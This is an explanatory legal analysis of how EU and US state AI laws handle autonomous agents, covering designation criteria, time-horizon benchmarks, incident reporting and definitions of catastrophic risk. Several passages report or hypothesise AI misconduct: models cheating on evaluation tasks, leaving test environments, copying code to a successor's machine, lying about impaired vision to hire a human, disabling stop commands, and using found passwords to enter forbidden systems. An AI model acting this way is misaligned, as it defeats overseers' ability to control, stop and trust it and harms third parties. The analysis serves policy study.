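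The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people a few days before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Its work includes the large models that already count as systemic-risk models, so a search for unusually autonomous small models would have to share the same staff. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but without prejudice to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular number of staff.

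The Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel directly as outside evaluators, or select other experts after an open call. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it could make suitable experts harder to find because many people with relevant experience have worked with the main AI companies. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical help on AI safety, and part of the contract is reserved for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

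### Has the Commission designated a model?

The Commission appears not to have designated any model under Article 51(1)(b). Its page on Article 52 links to guidelines but not to any designation decision or list of systemic-risk models. Its help-desk entry on agents describes designation based on autonomy as possible but gives no example.

An unattributed web page describes a "Decision 2026/SR-01" of May 2026. The Commission's pages on the procedure do not confirm it, so the claim is not reliable unless the Commission publishes the decision. The scientific panel had also not yet been appointed in May, so a designation then could not have followed a qualified alert.

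The lack of cases is not very surprising, because the most capable models are almost certainly above 10^25 operations, so the presumption already covers them. Also, during the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission could designate a model but could not yet evaluate one, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how much a model can do without help is the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

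P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so the time horizon is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts.

A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, and the model might finish one in 40 minutes. A model with this horizon still fails many ten-hour tasks. If *β* is 0.7, it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a human about two and a half hours. Someone who wants to leave an agent unattended would probably care more about the two-and-a-half-hour figure.

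In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how METR scored runs where the model cheated, for example by passing a test without doing the task as intended. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider these estimates robust. In May, it had also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit that both of the larger estimates exceed.

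Sol is almost certainly above the EU's compute threshold, so the Commission would not need Annex XIII to classify it. Its score still matters because designating another model requires comparing that model with the most advanced ones. Suppose the hypothetical coding model has a horizon of 12 hours and never cheats. If Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, the smaller model matches it. If Sol's is 71 hours, the smaller model reaches only about a sixth of that, and if it is 270 hours, less than a twentieth. The Commission could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the smaller model depending on which figure it uses for Sol.

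The strictest figure seems best for this purpose, because equivalence should depend on the tasks a model can actually do. Cheating is still relevant to autonomy, because a model that finds an unplanned way past an obstacle, without anyone suggesting it, shows a kind of independence that a regulator would want to know about. It would make more sense for evaluators to report that behaviour separately than to let it raise the score.

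A time horizon is fairly good evidence of a model's "level of autonomy" in software work if the test tasks are long enough to measure it. It is much weaker evidence of autonomy in other work, such as laboratory planning or financial administration. It also provides little information about the model's scalability or its access to tools in normal use.

### One model on two harnesses

Test results also depend on the harness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, published two scores for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of these environments.

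Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which does not favour any provider, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Such features control how much of a long history remains in the model's context when it chooses its next move.

Point (e) refers to the capabilities "of the model", which favours the Standard result of 62.7%. ARC Prize also treats that as its like-for-like figure. But the 99.9% score still partly reflects the model's capabilities, since better notes alone would not get a weak model to that score. It shows what Astra can do with good support, which a customer building an agent on Astra will presumably want to provide.

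The most serious mistake would be to compare models tested on different harnesses. A small model that scored 65% with its own provider's software would look slightly better than Astra on the Standard harness, although Astra reaches almost 100% with OpenAI's software. The Commission could avoid this by testing both models on a common harness and then testing each with the best software available for it. If the small model matched the leading models only on the common harness, the Commission would have a weaker case for designating it than if it matched them in both tests.

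The example does not fit neatly under "the tools it has access to". Most people would call a web browser or a command line a tool, but would hesitate to call a method of managing memory one. Either can help a model finish a task it would otherwise get stuck on. If the Commission recorded only the tools in a test, but not how the harness handled memory, retries and permissions, it could miss the main reason for a result.

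ARC-AGI-3 is also better evidence of a model's ability to learn new tasks, another part of point (e), than of its autonomy. The model acts without help during the test, but the benchmark mainly measures how well it adapts to something unfamiliar.

### What each kind of evidence could prove

| Evidence | What it could support under point (e) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, with cheating counted as failure | Level of autonomy in software work | Narrow range of tasks; unreliable above 16 hours |
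| Score on a common harness | Comparison with the most advanced models | May understate what the model can do in a finished product |
| Score on the provider's own harness | What the model can do with good support | Combines the abilities of the model and the software |
| Product documentation | Tools that the provider supplies | Shows access to tools, but not skill in using them |
| Prices, speed and records of parallel use | Scalability | The provider holds most of the data |
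| Reports of real incidents | Behaviour that tests did not reveal | Often unclear how typical it is, or how much the harness contributed |
| The Commission's own evaluation | Any of the above, under known conditions | Needs a legal basis, staff and time |

The Commission would not need evidence from every row to designate a model. For the hypothetical coding model, a strong case might combine a strict time horizon close to the frontier's, a similar result on a common harness, documentation showing that the product includes a command line, and prices low enough for a customer to run thousands of copies. Each item would answer an objection to another. For example, the provider could argue that software benchmarks exaggerate autonomy in practice, but this would be harder to maintain if it sold the model for unattended work.

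Incident reports require the most careful interpretation. If an agent deleted a company's database, that would show that the model could carry out a harmful action under those conditions, but not that it was as capable as the leading models, since a simple script can also delete a database. An incident in which an agent found and exploited an unknown security flaw would be much better evidence of the model's capabilities.

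### What the Joint Research Centre's studies propose

The Joint Research Centre (2025) has published six external studies to help with classification. A pool of 15 experts worked on them between September 2024 and June 2025. The studies cover compute thresholds, the definition of a general-purpose model, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach. None has autonomy or agents in its title.

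The most developed proposal for measuring capabilities is the weighted benchmark score of Hobbhahn and colleagues. The Astra result suggests that, for agentic tasks, their method would also need to hold the harness (the software around the model) constant. Otherwise a provider could change its model's score by switching harnesses, even with the same weights and benchmark.

To measure reach, Röttger and colleagues propose that providers above certain thresholds report monthly user counts to the enforcement authority, covering both direct users and access through APIs. They wanted a measure that providers could check fairly easily. Although they do not suggest this, a similar measure might work for autonomy, such as the number of agent sessions that continue for more than an hour without human input. However, this would measure how people use the model, so a capable model that nobody had yet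 used as an agent would score zero.

Röttger and colleagues also exclude risks from using a model in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, so their measure would miss an agent that a dozen people use to manage part of an electricity grid.

The study of modified models proposes using changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. That makes sense for fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. For an agent, evaluators would also have to hold the harness constant to attribute a change in behaviour to the model.

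## What EU law requires about autonomous capabilities once a model is classified

The provider of a systemic-risk model has the same four extra duties however the model came to be classified. If the Commission designated the small coding model from the earlier example, partly because of its autonomy, its provider would have the same duties as the provider of a much larger chatbot that cannot act by itself. Autonomy becomes relevant again when the provider assesses the model's risks, because it is one possible source of them.

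### The four duties in Article 55

According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of a non-profit organisation's website about the Act, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources", that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
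- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

As Soares reported, breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Article 55 does not mention autonomy. None of its duties begins at a certain level of autonomy, and none ends if the provider removes the model's access to a browser. Autonomy is relevant through the article's reference to the "sources" of systemic risk, because recital 110 lists a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the factors that influence that risk.

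### A voluntary code

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after independent experts led the drafting. Its Safety and Security chapter, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. The chapter has ten commitments, divided into more specific measures.

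Providers do not have to sign the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to Soares, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. If Meta had a systemic-risk model, it would still have every duty in Article 55, but would have to persuade the Commission by other means that it had met them.

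*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law. A harmonised standard would give providers more certainty, because following one creates a legal presumption that they comply with the duties it covers.

The passages on autonomy are therefore commitments by the companies that signed. The Commission would probably also use them to judge a company that had not signed, since it would otherwise have to decide from scratch what an adequate assessment of an agent involves.

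### The passages on autonomy

The European Commission's help-desk entry on agents lists seven passages of the chapter as examples of how the Code deals with autonomous capabilities and agentic use.

| Passage | Subject | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | Capability to operate autonomously | Consider it as a possible source of systemic risk |
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | Capability for long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | Same |
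| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Access to tools, other AI models, computing power or physical systems | Same |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | Level of human oversight, "e.g. degree of model autonomy" | Same |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Interactions with other AI models or systems | Same |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Conditions for testing | At least match the skills of likely misusers and the harness and tools of the expected use |
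| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents" | Use them where appropriate; they are one of eight examples of safety mitigations |

Autonomy appears twice in the table because the Code treats a model's ability to work alone (Appendix 1.3.1) separately from how much people actually let it do so (Appendix 1.3.3). A model that can run a week-long software project but must ask for approval at every step would have a lot of autonomy in the first sense and very little in the second.

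The Code treats tools in the same way. It lists access to tools in Appendix 1.3.3 and the capability to use them in point 13 of Appendix 1.3.1, which the Commission does not name. This is clearer than point (e) of Annex XIII, which mentions only access. A provider that removes a tool takes away the model's access to it without changing the model's ability to use it.

The five passages in Appendix 1.3 require little by themselves. They list autonomy, planning, tools, oversight and interactions for providers to consider when identifying risks, but set no maximum level for any of them.

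Appendix 3.2 has more force because it prevents a provider from testing a bare model and calling it harmless when customers will run it in a sophisticated harness. The tests must reflect the integrations the provider plans or is considering. They must also reflect integrations used with similar models if the provider knows about them and cannot rule out similar use of its own model. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. A provider assessing risk should give more weight to the higher score if customers will have a similar harness.

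Measure 5.1, point 7, is the only passage of the seven that mentions AI agents by name, and the weakest. Its examples are model identifications, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. With an identifier, a bank could see which model was behind an agent that was trying to open an account on its website. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for Mila, a Canadian research institute, includes such techniques among the safety mitigations that the Code requires. But the measure introduces them as examples and joins them with "and/or", so a provider could comply without using any of them.

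The cybersecurity commitment is also relevant to autonomy, although the Commission does not name it. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models. One of the Code's objectives is to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, for example by running the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). This part of the Code covers unauthorised release, access and theft. If a model left its sandbox and broke into another company's network while its weights stayed in place, that would mainly be a failure of safety mitigation under Commitment 5.

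Commitment 6, on security, also exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available. Article 55 contains no such exemption.

### Loss of control

Every signatory must assess four "specified" systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The designated coding model would need a biological weapons assessment even if it were weak in biology, although the assessment's depth can be proportionate to the risk.

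The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intentions, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and a model autonomously creating or improving other AI models.

Under this definition, autonomy is different from loss of control. An agent that reorganises a company's files for a week without supervision is highly autonomous, but people have not lost control of it if they can redirect it or switch it off at any time. Autonomy still makes loss of control more dangerous, because a model that works for days between checks has longer to do damage before anyone notices.

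The word "reliably" makes the definition broad enough to cover a model that its operators can usually shut down, such as one that fails to stop once in every fifty times it is told to. This fault would hardly be a systemic risk in a single agent in one office, because the Act requires a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale, but it might well be one in a model that runs in a million agents.

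### Following one capability through the process

Suppose a signatory has trained a model that can use a browser and a command line for many hours without supervision. The signatory first has to identify the risks. It would consider the model's autonomy, planning and tool use as possible sources, then write scenarios for loss of control and cyber offence. In one scenario, a customer gives the agent administrator access to its servers over a weekend. The agent hits an obstacle, finds a password in an old file and uses it to enter a system the customer did not intend it to access.

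Next, the provider has to test whether this could happen. Under Appendix 3.2, the model would need a harness and tools like those its customers will have, so short questions about passwords would not be enough. The provider must also minimise the risk that the model hides its abilities or behaves better because it detects a test. The evaluation team must have enough computing power for long enough runs, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model as well. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

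The provider also has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and must apply a safety margin. Under the Code, the provider chooses the tiers and the size of the margin. For example, its next tier might begin when a model can complete a 40-hour network intrusion exercise without help, and its new model might manage exercises of up to 25 hours. With a 50% margin, the provider would treat the model as capable of 37.5 hours, just below the tier. A 100% margin would raise that figure to 50 hours, and the provider would have to apply the stronger safeguards it had planned for that tier. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and both could qualify, so the provider's choice would stand unless the Commission challenged it.

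Commitment 8 covers who makes such judgements inside the company. One way to satisfy its main measure includes giving responsibility for monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's report on interpreting this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), concentrates on that measure because it most needs clarification. The Commission does not seem to have published similar guidance on tiers or margins for autonomy.

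If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must reduce it before proceeding. It could limit the length of unsupervised sessions, monitor the model's actions for signs of intrusion, or give access only to vetted customers at first. It must then reassess the risk and check that the safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, would like regulators to clarify which mitigations they could demand. In an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), he suggested that these might include restricting internet access until a provider had dealt with its safety problems.

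The provider explains its decision in a Model Report, which must normally reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains all the relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For an agent, a sample could be the record of an entire run, including every command the agent issued, and an official could learn far more from that than from a final score.

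The provider must update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, more computing power while the model is running, and changes in how companies integrate the model into their products. The provider might therefore have to reassess its model when a popular new harness doubles how long the model can work alone, even though its weights haven't changed.

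### Reporting serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Autonomous conduct is neither necessary nor sufficient. A chatbot might cause a serious incident with a single piece of medical advice, and an agent that acts against its operator's wishes for days has not caused one if none of these harms results.

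The Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods, which start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| Result | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

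After the initial report, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

The five-day category is the most important one for agents, but its legal basis is somewhat uncertain. Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches in its definition of a serious incident, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over other interpretations. A provider could therefore argue that a break-in that damaged nothing was not a serious incident. A serious breach would probably still qualify, because it usually harms property or infringes data-protection rules, at least indirectly. It would also be odd for a company to sign a code with a deadline for reporting cyberattacks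 and then claim that the deadline rarely applies.

A failed attempt generally counts as a near miss. If a sandbox stopped a model from copying its weights, the provider would not have to send an incident report, but it might have to update its Model Report. Near misses are probably some of the best evidence of how a model behaves unsupervised, so this significantly limits what the AI Office learns promptly.

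According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May 2026 incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI and Anthropic did tell the Commission about later incidents before they became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. However, a private briefing may not include the chain of events and root cause that a final report must cover. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews article, reported that the AI Office later sent both companies formal information requests because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

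### Models still in testing

Agents can cause harm before their provider releases the model. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this because it covers risks from a model's "development". The Code also commits signatories to assessing risks before and after release.

The main difficulty is that Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. He said that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

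The Commission's reading seems reasonable for a model its developer intends to sell. Without it, the word "development" would add little to Article 55, and it would make little sense for Article 52 to require notification as soon as a provider knows its model will qualify. The argument is weaker for a model a company builds only for internal research, however autonomous it is.

### The company that builds the agent

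A start-up might buy access to a systemic-risk model, connect it to a payment service and sell it as a purchasing agent for small firms. The start-up decides how much the agent may spend and whether a person has to approve each order, but Article 55 does not apply to it because it does not provide the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and building an agent around a model takes none.

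There is a good case for placing the main duties on the model's provider anyway. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet presented a 2025 report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, which found that companies throughout the value chain have responsibilities, but that model providers bear particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources. The start-up could hardly test whether the model deceives evaluators, and it would be wasteful for many start-ups to try. The Code also requires the provider to consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software that others may build its model into.

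But a model provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do. The Code requires it to monitor the model inside its own products, while for other companies' products the provider relies on methods such as user feedback and incident forms. If the start-up raised its agent's spending limit from €500 to €50,000 and removed the approval step, the provider might never find out.

Some risks also arise only when agents interact. *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, by Gardhouse and Oueslati, two other members of The Future Society, describes cases where no model output is harmful in isolation. For example, thousands of purchasing agents might react to the same rumour of a shortage and cause a real one. The Code lists such interactions as a source of risk, and collusion and poor coordination as tendencies to look for. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that it gives no guidance on how to address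 these interactions or on whether model providers are responsible for them.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, also found potential gaps. Its European policy committee recommended making oversight continuous and dynamic, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). The duty to update Model Reports partly meets this recommendation for model providers, but the start-up has no equivalent duty unless its agent is a high-risk system.

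Two sets of Commission guidelines from 2026 do apply to companies that build agents. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the final transparency guidelines, which the Commission adopted on 20 July. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, and builders must make this disclosure the default wherever the agent is reasonably likely to have contact with people. The start-up's agent would have to tell a supplier's sales representative which firm it was buying for.

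The other set, draft guidelines of 19 May on high-risk systems, could have larger consequences. The Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its builder presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that the guidelines assess agents that coordinate linked actions as a single system, so a builder could not avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment agent into five smaller ones. Human involvement does not affect the classification. An agent marketed for "any office task" could therefore be high-risk even if a person approved everything it did, while the purchasing agent would probably fall outside the category.

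These draft guidelines narrow the gap, but the high-risk requirements for uses such as recruitment will not apply until December 2027. Until then, the start-up mostly has to follow the AI Act's transparency rules and its bans on harmful practices. It also has to comply with EU laws on data protection, the cybersecurity of digital products and product liability, among others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* maps these other laws in detail.

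Supervision also depends on who built the agent. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees both the model and the finished system when the same company or group provides them, while national authorities oversee most other systems. If OpenAI sold a purchasing agent based on its own model, the AI Office could examine the whole product. For the start-up's agent, the AI Office would oversee the model, and a national authority would oversee the system, including its spending limit and missing approval step.

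## How the state laws define catastrophic risk through autonomous conduct

The state laws deal with autonomy mainly through their definition of "catastrophic risk", the kind of harm that developers' safety plans and reports must address. The definition is almost identical in California, New York and Illinois. It can cover a disaster caused by a closely supervised model and exclude one caused by a highly autonomous model.

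### The parts of the definition

California defines catastrophic risk in section 22757.11 of its Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. A risk must meet all six parts of the definition.

| Part | Wording in SB 53 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "foreseeable and material risk" | Excludes remote or unforeseeable dangers |
| Developer's activity | "development, storage, use, or deployment" | Covers a model before and after release |
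| Causation | "materially contribute" | The activity need not be the only or main cause |
| Harm | "more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion | At least 51 deaths or serious injuries, or property damage or loss above $1 billion |
| Unit of counting | "a single incident" | Separate incidents do not add up |
| Model's conduct | "doing any of the following" | The model must do one of three listed things |

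The definition concerns a risk, so it can apply before anyone suffers harm. SB 53 sets no minimum probability. A one-in-twenty chance each year of a billion-dollar theft would surely be material, and a one-in-a-billion chance would not. For most risks in between, the developer has to judge whether the risk is material, and the Attorney General might later dispute that judgement.

The law defines deployment as making a model available to others, including for "combination with other software", so the definition can cover an agent that a customer builds. The start-up with the purchasing agent from the previous section would have no duties under SB 53 because it has not trained a frontier model, but the model's developer might have to consider what such an agent could do.

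The two kinds of harm have separate thresholds, and meeting either one is enough. An incident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million in property damage meets neither. Deaths and serious injuries probably count toward the same threshold, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet it.

"Property" includes intangible property, so stolen designs or digital currency should count. It is less clear that lost business does. If a cyberattack grounds an airline for a week, the airline loses revenue it would have earned, which is hard to describe as damage to its property. An attack could therefore cost the economy well over $1 billion without reaching the threshold.

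The single-incident requirement and the list of conduct after it make more sense if they apply to both property damage and harm to people. A lawyer might argue that they apply only to property damage, which comes immediately before them. The list would then not limit which deaths count, and any foreseeable way for a model to contribute to 51 deaths, including bad medical advice, would be a catastrophic risk.

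### Three kinds of conduct

The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be one of four crimes if a human did it (the autonomous-conduct clause);
- evading the control of its developer or user (the control-evasion clause).

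Autonomy is irrelevant to the weapons clause. The typical case is a model that answers a person's questions, with the person making every decision.

The autonomous-conduct clause covers cyberattacks and crimes only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which leaves a large gap. If a criminal group uses a model to attack a power company and approves each step, the attack is outside the clause even if it causes $5 billion in damage. The same attack could fall within the clause if the group started the agent and then left it alone, depending on what counts as meaningful oversight.

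The gap is odd because legislators had read about people using AI for cyberattacks. A September 2025 bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), discussed cyberattacks under malicious use and warned that hostile groups, including state-sponsored ones, could use AI to attack infrastructure such as power grids. The bill's text, which the analysis also summarised, already covered such attacks only when no human meaningfully oversaw them.

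### Crimes that need a state of mind

The four crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense". The test is whether the model's conduct would be one of them "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The crimes only identify the kinds of conduct that count, and do not make the model or its developer guilty of anything.

These crimes depend on a person's state of mind as well as their actions. Murder generally requires intent to kill or extreme disregard for life, and theft generally requires intent to take someone else's property. The clause replaces the model with a human but does not specify what that human knows or intends.

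The simplest approach is to look only at an agent's outward actions and assume the intent, but this turns accidents into crimes. If an agent moves $1.2 billion out of other people's accounts, the conduct counts as theft because a person who did the same would usually be a thief. Now suppose an agent running a chemical plant misreads a sensor, opens the wrong valve and kills 60 people. A human operator who made that mistake might be guilty of manslaughter or of no crime, but not of murder. If the test assumed intent, every fatal error by an unsupervised agent would count as murder, and legislators would have had little reason to list particular crimes.

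A court could instead try to establish what the model intended. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an agent might write that an account belongs to a stranger and then plan to empty it. Such reasoning would be useful evidence, although it may not reflect what produced the action. The court would also have to decide whether a model can intend anything. The legislature seems to have avoided that question by framing the test around a human committing the same conduct.

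The most workable reading probably changes only the actor. The imagined human has the information the model had and takes the same steps in the same order. A court can then infer intent from the circumstances, as it does when defendants deny intent. If an agent posed as a company's finance director, sent a bank a forged invoice and deleted the record of the transfer, a person who did the same would almost certainly have meant to steal. By contrast, a plant operator who misread a sensor, leading to deaths, would not have meant to kill.

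This reading has an awkward result when someone deceives the agent. Suppose a fraudster convinces an agent that he owns an account, and the agent empties it for him. A person who did the same with the same information would have made an honest mistake, so the agent's conduct would not be theft, although the fraudster's would. Even a billion-dollar fraud of this kind might fall outside the clause unless it was also a cyberattack.

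The list of crimes has gaps too. It omits manslaughter, arson and criminal damage. An agent with legitimate access to a refinery's controls could deliberately wreck the equipment without stealing or extorting anything. If no one was hurt, the developer could argue that this was not a listed crime, and that it was not a cyberattack either because the agent was allowed to use the controls.

None of the three state laws specifies whose criminal law applies. Crimes differ somewhat between states, and assault, for example, requires an injury in some but only an attempt or a threat in others. These differences should rarely matter, because the definitions require such large harm.

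### What counts as a cyberattack

The hypothetical-crime test does not apply to cyberattacks, so a cyberattack does not have to match any crime. None of the three laws defines "cyberattack", although all three define "property" and "model weight".

A cyberattack usually means a deliberate attempt to break into, damage or disrupt a computer system without permission. This definition works for an agent that finds a security flaw in a bank's network and uses it to destroy records. Other cases are less clear:

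- An agent uses a password it found to enter a system that is off limits, as in the earlier risk scenario. It has exploited no technical flaw, but its access is unauthorised, so most security specialists would probably call this an attack.
- An agent repeats a request millions of times because of an error and crashes a hospital's computers. The effect is the same as that of a deliberate attack, but there is no hostile purpose.
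- A bank hires a company to test its defences with an agent, and the agent moves into a supplier's network that the bank did not authorise it to test. The work inside the bank is not an attack, but the work inside the supplier's network probably is.

The hospital example raises the problem of intent again. Someone has to decide what purpose the agent had if an attack requires one, but without that requirement a badly written loop could count as a cyberattack. The approach that works for the crimes would also help here, because a court could consider whether a person who took the same steps with the same information would have been attacking the system.

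California has no obvious way to settle the meaning of "cyberattack" outside the courts. The annual review by its Department of Technology does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". Under SB 53, however, courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a fairly broad meaning. New York has more flexibility because the RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, allows the office that implements it to adopt rules. The office could probably define "cyberattack" without a new law.

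### Evading control

The control-evasion clause reads "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It has no oversight test and does not require a crime. The other parts of the definition still apply, so an agent that ignores its stop command and deletes a few emails does not pose a catastrophic risk for that reason alone.

Suppose a payments agent disables its operator's stop command because the command would interrupt its task, then sends $1.5 billion to the wrong accounts by mistake while staff supervise it. The incident falls outside the autonomous-conduct clause because the agent was supervised and its mistake is not theft by the test above. It still falls within the control-evasion clause.

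"Evading" suggests that the model acts to escape control. This makes the clause narrower than loss of control in the EU's Code of Practice, which does not depend on how people lost control. For example, if a shutdown command fails because of a damaged cable, the operators have lost control even though the model has not evaded it.

The committee's September analysis drew a similar distinction. It described a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing into other boats, and treated this as a malfunction. It then described models that had shown "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight". In one experiment, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor.

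Another of the committee's examples fits the clause less well. During a test, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off a website, and claimed to have impaired vision. If that worked, the model would get around the website's controls, but the clause covers only control by the model's developer or user. It would apply only if one of them had forbidden the model to do this.

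Because of the word "or", a model that obeys its user but disables its developer's monitoring could meet the test. If a user removes the safeguards from a model with published weights, however, the user has caused the developer's loss of control. A model that refuses a user's request because of its developer's safety rules has arguably escaped the user's control, but calling that evasion would be strange when the developer's control is working.

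The control-evasion clause is easy to confuse with part of the definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state. All three laws list four kinds of incident, one of which involves a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The definition of catastrophic risk does not mention deceptive techniques, so the control-evasion clause also covers a model that evades control openly, for instance by blocking a shutdown command. The clause applies to evading a user as well as a developer. It also has no exception for behaviour in evaluations designed to elicit it, which the reporting provision excludes.

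The two clauses often overlap because a model that escapes control usually also lacks supervision. The table assumes that each event is a single incident with harm above one of the thresholds.

| What the model does | Autonomous-conduct clause | Control-evasion clause |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a bank overnight on its user's instructions, with nobody checking | Yes, if giving the instructions was not meaningful oversight | Probably not, unless it also evades its developer's controls |
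| Breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company | Yes | Yes |
| Blocks a stop command and misdirects payments while staff watch | No | Yes |
| Helps a hacker who approves every step | No | No |
| Misreads a sensor in a chemical plant and releases gas | No | No |

The last row shows most clearly that autonomy alone does not make an event a catastrophic risk under these laws. The agent acts completely alone and kills dozens of people, but the event does not meet the definition because the agent does not attack anything, commit any of the listed crimes or escape anyone's control.

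### Exclusions

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes three kinds of risk, and each law excludes one kind of financial loss in a separate section.

A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot rely on a competitor's chatbot giving the same answer. This exclusion mainly affects the weapons clause. It should give little protection to the developer of an agent that launches a cyberattack with published code, because the harm comes from running the code, not from the information in it.

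**Lawful activity of the federal government.** This would cover a lawful military cyber operation, for instance. It does not mention state or foreign governments.

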